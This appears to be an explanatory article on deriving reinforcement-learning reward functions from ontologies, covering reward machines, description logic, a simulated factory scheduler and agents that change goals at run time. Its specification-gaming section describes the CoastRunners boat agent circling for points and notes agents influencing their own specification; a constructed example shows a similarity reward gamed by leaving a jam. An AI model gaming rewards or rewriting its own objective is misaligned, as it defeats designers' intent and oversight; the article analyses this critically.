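# Deriving an agent's reward function from an ontology, and changing its objective at run time

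## Reward functions, reward machines and ontologies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward, and over many attempts it learns to make the long-run total as high as possible. The reward function is the rule that produces this number. As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Reward Machines* (2020), someone has to program the reward function, and doing it well takes knowledge of the field in which the agent will work.

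In computer science, an ontology is a formal, machine-readable description of a field: its concepts, their properties and the relations between them. Some are very large, such as the clinical ontology SNOMED-CT, which had 397,924 concepts in February 2014, as Alsubait, Parsia and Sattler report in *Measuring Similarity in Ontologies*.

A small literature, most of it from University College Dublin, derives reward functions from ontologies. *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* (Ghanadbashi, Zarchini and Golpayegani, 2024) describes a factory scheduler that does this. Whoever builds the ontology marks properties, such as an order's waiting time, as good or bad, and the agent tries to raise the good ones and lower the bad ones. Because the agent can consult the ontology at any moment, it can acquire new reward functions while it works. Whether this is a sensible way to give an agent its objective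 depends on how a reward function affects behaviour, what an ontology can express, and what it means for an objective to change.

### The decision problem

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states S, the situations the agent can be in; a set of actions A; a transition function p(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′; a reward function r(s, a, s′); and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

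A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The expected discounted return of a policy is the average, over everything that chance might do, of the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after it, and so on. An optimal policy makes this average as large as possible from every state. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the seventh action contributes 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, and the same reward on the tenth action contributes about 0.39. So the agent hurries. It will also accept a poor reward now for the sake of a better one later, as long as the sum comes out ahead, and for this reason the effects of a reward function are hard to read off from any single step.

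In a partially observable process, the agent receives an observation, such as a noisy sensor reading, instead of the state. Two states that require different actions can therefore produce the same observation.

### Reward machines

Some rewards depend on earlier events that the state doesn't record. For example, a robot in a workshop might have to fetch a part from a store and deliver it to a bench. If the state records only the robot's position, no function r(s, a, s′) can express this reward, because the robot should be rewarded for reaching the bench only if it has a part, and its position there is the same either way.

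A reward machine supplies the missing memory. It is a finite-state machine, meaning a device with a finite number of internal states and fixed rules for moving between them, and it has four components:

- U, the set of machine states;
- u₀, the state in which the machine starts;
- δᵤ, the state-transition function, which gives the next machine state from the present one and from the propositions that are now true;
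- δᵣ, the reward-transition function, which gives the reward for each move from one machine state to another.

A labelling function L connects the machine to the world. It takes a transition (the old state, the action and the new state) and returns the propositions that have become true, such as "at the store" or "at the bench". Two machine states are enough for the workshop.

| Machine state | True proposition | Next machine state | Reward |
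|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no part) | at the store | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ (no part) | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (carrying a part) | at the bench | u₀ | 1 |
| u₁ (carrying a part) | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

This is the simplest version of the definition, with one number for each move, and it follows *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by Illanes, Yan and colleagues. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead attach the reward to the machine's current state, let it be a function of s, a and s′ rather than a single number, and add terminal states that end the task. Ghanadbashi and colleagues keep the reward on the move between states but also make it a function. All versions have finite memory, so none can express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as the number of times the robot has ever visited the bench.

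The workshop machine gives no reward in u₀, but the robot's choices there still affect its return. Suppose the workshop has two stores. The near one is two steps from the robot and eight from the bench, and the far one is four steps from the robot and three from the bench. If the robot uses the near store, it gets a part sooner but delivers it on the tenth step, which contributes 0.39 to the return. If it uses the far store, it delivers the part on the seventh step, which contributes 0.53. A robot that maximises the whole return therefore chooses the far store.

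Standard learning methods for reward machines optimise return across all the machine states together. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that an environment with a reward machine is equivalent to an ordinary Markov decision process in which each state pairs an environment state s with a machine state u. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can run on these pairs, and what the robot learns about the value of carrying a part then influences the choices it makes before it has one.

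One of their methods speeds this up by using each step to learn about every machine state. When a robot reaches the bench empty-handed, it learns that doing so earns nothing in u₀, and from the same step it learns how to reach the bench in u₁. With tabular Q-learning, a basic algorithm that stores an estimate of the return for each state and action, the method converges on an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

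The exception is a hierarchical method from the same paper, which trains a separate sub-policy for each move between machine states and gives it a bonus for making the move. The method can learn fast, but each sub-policy makes its own move as quickly as it can, regardless of what follows. In the workshop, the method would send the robot to the near store. Something similar could happen in the ontology-based scheduler, where Ghanadbashi and colleagues assign a separate learner to each machine state.

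Everything a reward machine does also depends on the labelling function. Most research assumes a perfect one, but Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that real ones rely on sensors or AI models, which make mistakes. If a faulty sensor in the workshop reports "at the store", the machine moves to u₁, and the robot then collects its reward for arriving at the bench with nothing. The list of propositions is also fixed in advance, so a machine whose designer never included "the bench is on fire" cannot respond to a fire. Ghanadbashi and colleagues use ontologies largely to fill that gap, since an agent can combine an ontology's concepts into propositions that nobody listed beforehand.

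### Ontologies and what follows from them

Modellers commonly write ontologies in a description logic, one of a family of formal languages with exact rules about what follows from what. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, in *Description Logics*, set out the building blocks: concepts, which stand for sets of individuals; roles, which stand for relations between two individuals; and names for single individuals. The statements that modellers build from these are axioms. Here are two from the Dublin group's factory domain:

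Order ⊑ Thing ⊓ ∃has.WaitingTime

WaitingTime ⊑ Time

In words, every order is a thing that has at least one waiting time, and every waiting time is a kind of time. (⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "at least one".) An engineer would call the waiting time a property of the order, but here it is a concept, and the role "has" links the order to it.

A reasoner is a program that works out what else must be true if the axioms are true. It infers from the two axioms above that every order has some time. Given that a certain car repair is an order, it also infers that the repair has a waiting time, even if no one has recorded one. In a less obvious example from Alsubait and colleagues, one axiom states that every animal eats something, and another that a carnivore is an animal that eats only animals. Together they imply that every carnivore eats at least one animal, but neither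 axiom implies this alone.

A description D is a subsumer of a concept C if the ontology entails that C is a kind of D. The Dublin papers use the word for the whole set of such descriptions. Strictly the set is infinite, because one can always tack another "or" onto a true description, so Alsubait and colleagues fix a finite list of candidates first and then check each one. The shortest list contains only the concept names in the ontology. A longer one contains every expression that occurs in the axioms, and a longer one still adds expressions of the form "has at least one such-and-such". For Order, with the two axioms above, the check goes like this:

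- Thing: yes.
- Time: no. An order has a time without being one.
- Has at least one WaitingTime: yes, directly from the axiom.
- Has at least one Time: yes, by combining the axioms.

Ghanadbashi and colleagues give a different set for the same two axioms, and their set includes Time. This is a mistake under the standard rules, but it probably does little harm in their model, where the agent mostly uses the set as a label to recognise what kind of situation it is in.

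Their reading of ∀ departs further from standard usage. They take it to mean that all instances of a concept have a property, whereas in description logic ∀has.Size describes things that have nothing except sizes. Their full axiom for Order contains both ∀has.Size and ∃has.WaitingTime, so an ordinary reasoner would infer that an order's waiting time is a size. It is safer to follow their explanations of the axioms than to run the axioms through an off-the-shelf reasoner.

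Axioms in description logic are used to deduce new facts, not to check existing ones as a database constraint does. Krötzsch and colleagues call confusing the two a very common source of modelling errors. Suppose an axiom restricts the priority of an order to low, medium or high, and a clerk enters "urgent". A database with that constraint would reject the entry. A reasoner takes the axiom to be true and, since most description logics allow one thing to have several names, infers that "urgent" is another name for one of the three. An ontology that restricts an agent to certain values therefore needs a separate check to enforce them.

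For a reasoner, a name has only the meaning that the axioms give it. The factory ontology labels each property positive, negative or neutral. This label is called a "belief", but it is a value judgement, not a probability. A reasoner can infer that waiting time has the label NegativeBelief, but it does not follow logically that an agent should minimise waiting time. People have added that rule from outside the logic, and the case for deriving rewards from ontologies depends heavily on whether it is a good rule.

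### Specification gaming

An agent can earn high reward by doing something nobody wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe a well-known early case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect good racing closely enough. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to their reappearance.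 Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The score in CoastRunners was a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designer wants. Proxies are common in reinforcement learning, and many do no harm. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true objective. The boat's score fails that test. The learning algorithm was not at fault. Krakovna and colleagues add that a better algorithm can make things worse, since it may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss. A reward that an agent derives from the label on waiting time is also a proxy.

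### What it means to change the objective

An agent's objective is the reward function it is actually set to optimise, together with any constraints. People say an agent is "changing its objective" in at least four different situations, and an argument that holds for one often fails for the others.

Suppose one of the workshop's stores runs out of parts. When the robot finds this out, it starts going to the other store. Its behaviour has changed because it has new facts, but its reward function is the same.

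When the robot picks up a part, the reward machine moves from u₀ to u₁ and the robot begins to receive reward at the bench. The designer wrote both rewards and the rule for switching between them in advance. Toro Icarte and colleagues proved an equivalence that shows the reward machine is a single fixed reward function over pairs of environment state and machine state. A robot that optimises over these pairs takes the switch into account while it is still looking for a part.

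A person can also edit the objective in a way that the existing reward function did not provide for. For example, a foreman might decide that deliveries to a second bench will now count double.

Finally, the agent may write a reward itself. In a doctoral thesis, *Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments*, Ghanadbashi (2024) proposes a model in which agents evolve their goals or generate new ones when they meet unforeseen situations. A workshop robot might come across an unfamiliar machine, look it up in the ontology, find that idle time carries a negative label, and begin to minimise it. People wrote the ontology and the rule that turned the label into a reward, but no one approved the reward itself. If the ontology stays fixed and its designer can foresee what the agent will derive from it, this is arguably just a planned switch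 with a very long list of cases. That description is much less plausible if the ontology grows while the agent is running.

The foreman's opinion and the stored ontology are both part of the world the agent acts in. Krakovna and colleagues point out that any task specification has a physical form, in a computer's memory or in someone's head, and that an agent in the real world may be able to influence it.

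Which of these changes a designer should permit is a matter of dispute, and so is the prior question of what domain knowledge should do to an objective at all. There are four main views:

- The Dublin group has the agent derive its reward functions from the ontology and revise them as new situations arise.
- On a more conservative view the objective stays fixed, and domain knowledge only helps the agent reach it, through hints that speed up learning or rules that remove actions from its choice.
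- Others leave changes to people, who edit the agent's rules and preferences while it runs.
- The last view treats any written objective, labels included, as evidence of what the designer wants, which the agent has to interpret and may be unsure about.

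## Deriving reward functions from an ontology

Saeedeh Ghanadbashi wrote most of the Dublin work on rewards with Fatemeh Golpayegani, who also supervised the thesis. They think an agent in a changing environment should work out its reward functions from knowledge of its field, because people who write rewards by hand cannot keep up with the changes. The main complaints, given in *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing*, are that hand-written rewards take time and expertise to write, cover only some of the situations the agent will meet, and carry over badly from one factory to another.

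Ghanadbashi illustrates the problem of missing cases with a traffic light controller whose goal is to keep waiting times low for all vehicles. After an accident, an ambulance has to get through. If the reward counts every vehicle's wait equally, the controller may well hold the ambulance at a red light. The designer could add a term for ambulances, but the same problem would arise with the next unforeseen event. An ontology of road traffic may already list ambulances as emergency vehicles, which the agent can use in its reasoning when one appears.

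The group objects to three other ways of avoiding handwritten rewards. A program can infer a reward by watching an expert, but only if an expert is available. A program can learn a reward machine from experience, but someone must first list its propositions. People can also coach the agent as it works, for instance by voice, but they sometimes give the wrong reward or give it too late.

These objections are fair, but people also have to write an ontology in advance, and Ghanadbashi concedes that building one takes time, expertise and constant upkeep. The approach is worthwhile only if general knowledge that people write down once covers more situations than a reward written for a single task. The factory example offers some support for this. From ten labelled properties that the scheduler can observe, the method extracts thirty reward functions for six different decisions.

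### From observations to events

The thesis calls the method "adaptive reward definition". It is one of twelve methods in a larger model, OntoDeM (ontology-enhanced decision-making). Another of the twelve lets the agent change its goal altogether.

The agent begins with raw sensor data. It uses the Semantic Sensor Network ontology, a general vocabulary for describing sensors and what they measure, to link each reading to a property and each property to a thing. For example, it interprets a reading of 200 as the waiting time of an order. This produces a schema, a structured description of the concepts, properties and relations that the agent can observe at that moment.

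In the factory, the scheduler observes only what is at its current location. While it chooses an order, its schema contains the concept Order and three properties: waiting time, due date and priority. When it then chooses a work area, the schema contains machines, groups of machines and work areas, with six properties between them.

The agent looks for new rewards when its schema has changed by more than a set threshold. The thesis measures the change by the Jaccard distance between the old schema A and the new one B:

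distance = 1 − (number of items in both A and B) / (number of items in A or B)

The distance between choosing an order and choosing a work area is 1, because the two schemas have nothing in common. The distance between choosing a work area and choosing a group of machines is only 2/9, or about 0.22, because seven of the nine concepts and properties stay the same. Neither figure appears in the publications, but both follow from the published lists of concepts and properties. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent would overlook the move to choosing a group of machines, even though the published reward machine has a separate state for that decision. Ghanadbashi leaves the study of good thresholds to future work.

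When the agent notices a change, it extracts the subsumer of what it observes and treats this whole set of descriptions as one proposition, which names its new situation. For choosing an order, the set includes "has a due date, which is positive", "has a waiting time, which is negative" and "has a priority, which is negative". If the reward machine doesn't have this proposition yet, the agent adds it and a transition to a new machine state. In the factory model, each move from one state to the next earns a fixed reward of 1, in addition to any reward the agent earns within a state.

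The proposition was not previously in the reward machine, but the agent builds it from concepts already in the ontology. An event that none of those concepts describes therefore cannot produce a new state.

### From labels to rewards

The agent next looks up the belief label of each property it observes. The factory ontology has labels for 22 properties:

| Label | Properties |
|---|---|
| Positive | working time, due date, profit rate, machine count, processing capacity, source capacity, sink capacity |
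| Negative | waiting time, idle time, setup time, failure time, repair time, failure rate, priority, distance, cost over time, maintenance cost |
| Neutral | size, location, operation step, mobility |
| Depends on the value | status: positive if working, negative if idle or failed |

In the same step, the agent deduces which values each property may take, again from the property's relations to other things in the ontology. It writes these limits as a constraint H(f) ≤ 0, where f is the property. For example, if a machine's queue may hold at most six orders, H is the number of orders minus six.

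The labels and the constraints come together in the central rule of the method:

- If f has a positive label, choose the action that maximises f, subject to H(f) ≤ 0.
- If f has a negative label, choose the action that minimises f, subject to H(f) ≤ 0.
- If f has a neutral label, leave it out of the rewards.

Strictly, this is a rule for choosing an action, not a reward function. It compares actions by their immediate effect on f, not by the total over time. In the factory test, the group gives the property to a learning algorithm as its reward, so the rule is probably best read as shorthand for a reward of f when the label is positive and minus f when it is negative. The publications describe the factory rewards in words, such as "minimizing the waiting time of orders", but give no formula for the number that the agent receives.

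A label also gives a reward's sign but not its size. Idle time and waiting time are both negative, but the ontology does not specify how many minutes of one are worth a minute of the other. This matters only when the agent follows several rewards, but then it matters a great deal. *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* lists a way of weighting objectives as future work.

The agent does all this while it is running, so the amount of computation the reasoning takes matters. Ghanadbashi puts it at O(n² + p × l), where n is the number of concepts, p the number of properties and l the work of reasoning about one property. In the worst case, doubling the number of concepts quadruples the work of extracting the subsumer. This is not a problem for a factory model with a few dozen concepts, but it could be for an ontology the size of SNOMED-CT.

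### Rewards that the agent cannot affect

Some of the extracted rewards are useless for the decision at hand. When the scheduler chooses a machine, it can observe how many machines are in the group. Machine count has a positive label, so the rule produces the reward "maximise the machine count". But the count is the same whichever machine the scheduler picks, so every choice earns the same reward and the agent learns nothing from it. The researchers therefore keep a reward only if the agent's choice affects its value, a test they call "action–reward binding".

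The test is sensible, but the ontology is not enough to apply it. Its axioms describe what an order or a machine has, but not what changes when the scheduler picks one. Someone has to judge that separately, and the published judgements look inconsistent. *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* rejects machine count as a reward for choosing a machine, but offers the due date and priority of orders as possible rewards for the same decision, even though choosing a machine changes neither.

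The agent can now start to learn from the surviving rewards. Each state of the reward machine has its own learner, which handles one decision and has its own reward. This keeps each learning problem small. However, a learner that picks work areas by distance could send every order to the nearest area, even when all the machines there are busy, much as the workshop robot could end up at the wrong store.

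A state can also have several learners for the same decision, each with a different reward. Every learner scores the possible actions and recommends the highest-scoring one. An aggregator then takes the action with the most recommendations.

### Choosing an order

The scheduler's first decision, which order to take from the queue at the source, shows how the parts fit together. The scheduler observes due date (positive), waiting time (negative) and priority (negative), and these give it three reward functions:

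- maximise the due date of orders;
- minimise the waiting time of orders;
- minimise the priority of orders.

The group explains that the due-date reward means taking orders with a low due date first and keeping those with a high due date for later. On this reading, the reward applies to the orders that remain in the queue. The other two rewards make sense in the same way, though if the due-date and priority labels were taken literally, the scheduler would pick the opposite kind of order.

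This constructed example has three orders and one free machine, which each order will occupy for 400 seconds. The due dates are the low, medium and high values in the thesis, counted from each order's arrival.

| Order | Due date | Waiting time so far | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 s | 200 s | high |
| B | 3,000 s | 2,500 s | medium |
| C | 5,000 s | 900 s | low |

The due-date learner recommends A, which has the earliest due date. The waiting-time learner recommends B, which has waited longest. The priority learner recommends A, because taking it removes the only high-priority order from the queue. A wins by two votes to one.

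B now has to wait another 400 seconds while the machine works on A, and then needs 400 seconds of its own, so it will be finished 3,300 seconds after it arrived, which is 300 seconds late. The vote doesn't take this into account because it counts only the recommendations, not the scores behind them. The waiting-time learner's vote for B would count the same if B had waited only 901 seconds, one second longer than C.

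A constraint could prevent the mistake. The publications give no worked constraint for the factory, so this one is also constructed. Suppose the ontology relates waiting time to due date so that the agent can deduce that no order may wait too long to be finished on time. For each order the scheduler passes over, H is the order's waiting time when the machine is next free, plus its processing time, minus its due date.

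| Order passed over | H | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 + 400 − 1,000 = 0 | yes, just |
| B | 2,900 + 400 − 3,000 = 300 | no |
| C | 1,300 + 400 − 5,000 = −3,300 | yes |

The scheduler may not pass over B, so it must take B now, regardless of the vote. It can then take A, which will be finished exactly on time, and then C.

If A had arrived 100 seconds earlier, however, every choice would break the limit. Taking B would make A late, taking A would make B late, and taking C would make both late. The method's rule doesn't cover that case. A working system would need a way to decide which limit to break, and the ontology would also have to contain the knowledge needed for that decision.

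### The factory test

Ghanadbashi and *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* report the same experiment in a simulated job shop, a factory where each order has to go through several operations in a particular sequence. Three sources generate orders, sixteen machines process them one at a time, and three "sinks" take away the finished ones. On average, the least reliable machines fail four times as often as the most reliable.

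The four scenarios combine a light or heavy load with loose or tight due dates. The sources generate three orders at each time step under a light load and six under a heavy load. The low due date of 1,000 seconds applies to 5% of orders when due dates are loose and 25% when they are tight. The group ran each method ten times in each scenario, with 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

The baseline, a scheduler from earlier work, uses simple rules for most decisions and a learning algorithm for one. The group replaced some of these rules with learners whose rewards are derived from the ontology. Both schedulers learn with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can change the agent's policy.

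| Decision | Rewards extracted | Baseline | With ontology-based rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the source | 3 | newest first | learner with the due-date reward, or three learners that vote |
| Work area | 6 | random | random |
| Group of machines | 5 | random | random |
| Machine | 8 | learner | learner with the working-time reward |
| Order from a machine's queue | 7 | oldest first | learner with the waiting-time reward at 4 machines, oldest first at the other 12 |
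| Sink | 1 | random | random |

The test used three of the thirty extracted rewards in the version without voting and five in the version with voting. The voters are the due-date, waiting-time and priority learners, and they vote only on which order to take from the source.

The next table gives the change from the baseline. Each cell shows the figure for the version without voting, followed by a slash and the figure for the version with voting.

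| Scenario | Machine utilisation | Orders processed | Waiting time | Failed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load, loose due dates | +5% / +15% | +6% / +16% | −13% / −3% | −68% / −51% |
| Light load, tight due dates | +11% / +14% | +14% / +16% | −8% / 0% | −73% / −53% |
| Heavy load, loose due dates | +12% / +16% | +14% / +16% | −9% / −1% | −41% / −18% |
| Heavy load, tight due dates | +16% / +19% | +15% / +18% | −6% / +1% | −32% / −4% |

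Without voting, the new scheduler does better on every measure in every scenario. Failed orders, which are those that miss their due date, fall by far the most, but the reduction shrinks as the load grows. The group also reports smaller improvements with tight due dates, because more orders are then urgent and machines are limited. That holds for waiting time, and for failed orders under a heavy load, but under a light load failed orders fell slightly more with tight due dates.

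The thesis also gives p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The layout is the same as before.

| Scenario | Machine utilisation | Orders processed | Waiting time | Failed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load, loose due dates | 0.00018 / 0.00018 | 0.00018 / 0.00018 | 0.00018 / 0.38 | 0.0022 / 0.054 |
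| Light load, tight due dates | 0.038 / 0.00024 | 0.00033 / 0.00018 | 0.00018 / 0.021 | 0.00025 / 0.00067 |
| Heavy load, loose due dates | 0.00018 / 0.00018 | 0.00018 / 0.00018 | 0.0013 / 0.50 | 0.00024 / 0.88 |
| Heavy load, tight due dates | 0.00077 / 0.00018 | 0.00018 / 0.00018 | 0.00033 / 0.62 | 0.00024 / 0.0065 |

All sixteen comparisons without voting are significant, as are eleven of the sixteen with voting. The value 0.00018, which comes up often, is what a Mann–Whitney test, a common test based on ranks, gives in its usual approximation when all ten runs of one method beat all ten runs of the other. If the thesis used that test, the two schedulers' results did not overlap in those cases, so the difference between them is real, whatever caused it.

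The voting figures for failed orders are harder to believe. A fall of 4% is significant, while falls of 18% and 51% are not. A change of 0% in waiting time is also significant. These results could occur if the runs varied much more in some scenarios than in others, but an error in one of the tables would also explain them.

Elsewhere, the thesis reports gains of up to 38% in processed orders for the job shop. Those gains come from a different experiment with eight machines, in which the ontology filled in faulty sensor data and was not used to define the rewards.

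### What voting changed

The group concludes that the scheduler works better without voting, since the three rewards conflict and a simple vote cannot balance them by importance. The number of failed orders is consistent with this. An order fails when it misses its due date, so the due-date reward is close to what this number measures. The learner at the source uses only that reward when there is no voting, whereas voting adds two more learners that can outvote the due-date learner.

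It fits the waiting times less well. Voting adds a learner rewarded only for reducing waiting, yet the average improvement in waiting time drops from 9% to 1%. Perhaps the other two learners outvote this one too.

Voting improved the other two measures in all four scenarios, keeping the machines busier and increasing the number of orders processed. The version without voting would suit a factory that pays heavy penalties for late delivery, while voting might be better where output matters most. The ontology cannot determine which version to use, because its labels have no weights.

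### What the ontology contributed

The baseline takes the newest order first, which is a poor rule for meeting due dates. Three or six new orders arrive at every step, so the older ones keep getting pushed back, and many will be late before the scheduler gets to them. The new scheduler replaces this rule with a trained learner that is rewarded for attending to due dates. That change would probably reduce late orders wherever the reward came from. The experiment does not include the simple rule of taking the order with the earliest due date first, which needs no ontology or learning.

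At the same time, the group also replaced the oldest-first rule with a learner for the queues of four machines, and gave a new reward to the learner that chooses machines. The new reward is the machines' working time. The hand-written one was their utilisation, which *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* calculates from working time, with an allowance for time lost to failures. For choosing machines, then, the ontology led to almost the same reward that people had already written. This is mildly encouraging for the labels, but it is hard to see how such a small change in reward could explain much of the gain.

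The experiment shows that the whole package beats this particular baseline in simulation, but not how much of the gain is due to the ontology. A test of that would keep the learners the same and change only the source of their rewards, with ontology-based rewards in one version, hand-written ones in another and perhaps randomly chosen labels in a third. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) reports a controlled study in small grid-world tasks for knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as "key opens door".

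The journal published its four reviewers' comments, and none of them asked for such a comparison. They asked about the number of episodes, breakdowns, energy use and tests in real factories. According to the replies to the reviewers, *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* tested the scheduler only in simulation and did not measure energy savings, although "sustainable" is in its title. The replies also explain that the simulation does not distinguish between products, so any sink can take any finished order.

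### Whether the agent adapted to anything

The argument for this method is that an agent can respond to an unforeseen event with a new reward, but the factory test does not appear to include such a case. The scheduler makes the same six decisions in the same sequence, and the published settings fix the rewards for each. Machines do break down during the simulation, but the settings contain no reward that takes effect when this happens, and the group lists better handling of breakdowns as future work. The four scenarios differ in the number of orders and the mix of due dates, but none introduces a kind of order, machine or event that is new to the scheduler.

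The test is closer to the case of the workshop robot that begins to receive reward at the bench once it has picked up a part. The rewards differ from one decision to the next, and people chose all of them before the simulation began. The ontology suggested the candidates, but the researchers picked three or five out of thirty, decided which decisions should have a learner, and left three of the six to chance. An agent that meets something new at run time would have to make those choices itself, and the method has no step for this.

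The constraints are also untested, so the evidence covers only the labels. H(f) is part of the thesis's algorithm, but it does not appear in the settings for the factory test. The algorithm in *Advancing Sustainable Manufacturing* goes straight from the schema to the rewards, with no constraint step.

### Earlier and later work

The method developed over several papers. In 2022, Ghanadbashi and Golpayegani published a model in which an agent could generate a new goal in an unforeseen situation, but only the goal of returning to an earlier, normal state. The following year, the workshop paper "Ontology-based adaptive reward functions" (OARF) derived rewards from labels. Its abstract, which the Dublin lab posted in MAS3's *Presenting at the 26th European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI)*, contrasts this approach with rewards that people write by hand or that programs infer from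 human demonstrations.

Like the later method, OARF created reward functions from positive and negative properties, but it did not deal with reward machines. An agent could derive a reward for its present situation but had no structure for recording which reward belonged to which situation. The 2024 paper added that structure and called the result ONTOADAPT-REWARD. The thesis, from the same year, added the constraints.

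The group does not seem to have published a follow-up in 2025 or 2026, so the tests it promised in real factories and with other kinds of production are still missing. *GO4RES* (Chan, Zilberman and Cheng, 2026) addresses the same problem by using goal models to help developers engineer and shape reward functions. A goal model is a software engineer's diagram of what a system should achieve and how its larger aims break down into smaller ones. This approach starts from the designer's aims, while the Dublin method starts from facts and labels about the field.

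Researchers have also begun to use large AI models to write reward machines from descriptions in ordinary language, including the code that recognises events. This weakens one of the Dublin group's reasons for using ontologies, because the first draft of a reward takes much less time to produce. It helps less with unforeseen events if the model writes the reward machine once, before training starts.

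## Letting the agent change its goal at run time

The factory scheduler gets a different reward for each decision, but its overall aim stays the same. In a bolder method, also from the Dublin group, the agent itself decides that its current goal no longer suits the situation and adopts another. Ghanadbashi distinguishes an agent's goal, the outcome it is trying to achieve, from its reward. In this method, however, the agent adopts a new goal by changing its reward function, so its objective changes too.

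### Goal-driven autonomy

The idea has a longer history in planning, the branch of AI in which a program works out a sequence of actions before it acts. The world can change while the agent is carrying out its plan, and sometimes the right response is a different goal and not just a better plan. In 2010 Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and David Aha set out an approach to this called goal-driven autonomy, which built on earlier work by Michael Cox. The agent goes through five steps:

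1. It forms expectations about what it will observe if the plan is working.
2. It detects a discrepancy between these expectations and what it observes.
3. It looks for an explanation of the discrepancy.
4. It formulates a goal that would deal with the cause.
5. It manages its goals, deciding which to pursue now and which to postpone or drop.

For example, a workshop robot might expect to reach the bench in three steps but get only halfway. It concludes that its wheels are slipping on oil from a leaking drum, and forms the goal of closing the drum's valve. It then has to decide whether to do this before or after delivering its part. The new goal helps only if the robot's explanation is correct, since closing the valve would achieve nothing if the real cause were a worn wheel.

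The last step can be difficult because new goals use up resources. A robot with enough charge for its deliveries may not have enough for the valve as well. Gogineni, Kondrakunta and colleagues propose that agents select and monitor their goals using priorities and estimates of the resources each goal needs.

Ghanadbashi objects that agents in earlier work of this kind do less well when an event calls for a goal that nobody has supplied. The Dublin method is meant to fill this gap, but it leaves out the explanation. It also has no expectations in the planner's sense, which are predictions of what the agent's own actions should have produced. The agent instead compares what it observes with fixed limits or with its previous observation.

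### What sets off a change

The method has three triggers, and the agent checks them at every step:

- **Reward:** the latest reward is below a lower limit or above an upper one.
- **State:** the situation has changed by more than a set amount since the previous step.
- **Importance:** a concept with a high importance weight appears, or the weights of all the observed concepts add up to more than they ever have under the current goal.

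For the state trigger, the agent needs a number V that sums up each state, such as how many vehicles are waiting at a junction. The change is then

D = |V(previous state) − V(current state)|

D is 40 both when the queue jumps from 10 vehicles to 50 and when a jam clears and the queue falls from 50 to 10. Similarly, the upper limit on the reward means that an unusually good result can trigger a change of goal as easily as a bad one. A goal-driven agent that expected the jam to clear would see no discrepancy.

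The state trigger can also miss a real problem that develops slowly. If the queue grows by two vehicles per step, it takes 20 steps to get from 10 to 50, and D is never more than 2. The reward trigger might still catch this, because a controller rewarded for cutting waiting times will do worse as the queue grows. The importance trigger is useful for events that hardly affect the numbers. For example, one ambulance adds only one vehicle to the queue, but its concept has a high weight.

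### Choosing from a list of goals

Once a trigger goes off, the agent looks through a list of rules of the form "if this is the situation, then adopt this goal". A constructed example for a junction might have two:

- If the main road has a queue that includes a bus, clear the main road.
- If the main road has a queue and an ambulance is waiting on the side road, clear the side road.

Both rules apply when the bus and the ambulance arrive together. The agent can use its stored preferences and constraints, or compare the importance weights of the concepts that distinguish the two rules. An ambulance has a higher weight than a bus, so the agent clears the side road. The weights are assigned to concepts, not individual vehicles, so six buses would count no more than one.

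People write the list of goals and the weights in advance. This part of the method is therefore a planned switch, much like a move between states of a reward machine. The designer can check each goal before the agent uses it.

### Going back to an earlier state

If no rule fits, the agent creates a goal of its own. It is always the same kind of goal, which is to make the situation more like an earlier one. The agent gets a "state similarity reward":

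R′ = 1 / D

The smaller the difference between the two states, the larger the reward. The agent reasons backwards from this reward to the actions that would increase it. Experts in the field decide how to combine R′ with the original reward R, and one option Ghanadbashi gives is to put R′ first.

Which earlier state the agent uses matters a great deal. In a constructed example, the queue has just jumped from 10 to 50, and one action would reduce it to 49 while another would reduce it to 12.

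| Queue after the action | R′ if D is measured from the previous step (50) | R′ if D is measured from the old normal state (10) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/39 ≈ 0.026 |
| 12 | 1/38 ≈ 0.026 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

The thesis's formula defines D between successive steps, as in the middle column. On that reading, the agent earns far more reward by leaving the junction jammed. It could keep earning 1 at every step by letting the queue alternate between 49 and 50. The state trigger would also stop firing almost at once, because D is only 1 at the next step, and nothing in the pseudocode keeps a new goal in force after the triggers stop firing.

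Ghanadbashi's explanations describe a return to a known earlier state, so the right-hand column probably matches the intended method. The agent would then have to store the last state before the jump and keep measuring from it, but the formula doesn't provide for this.

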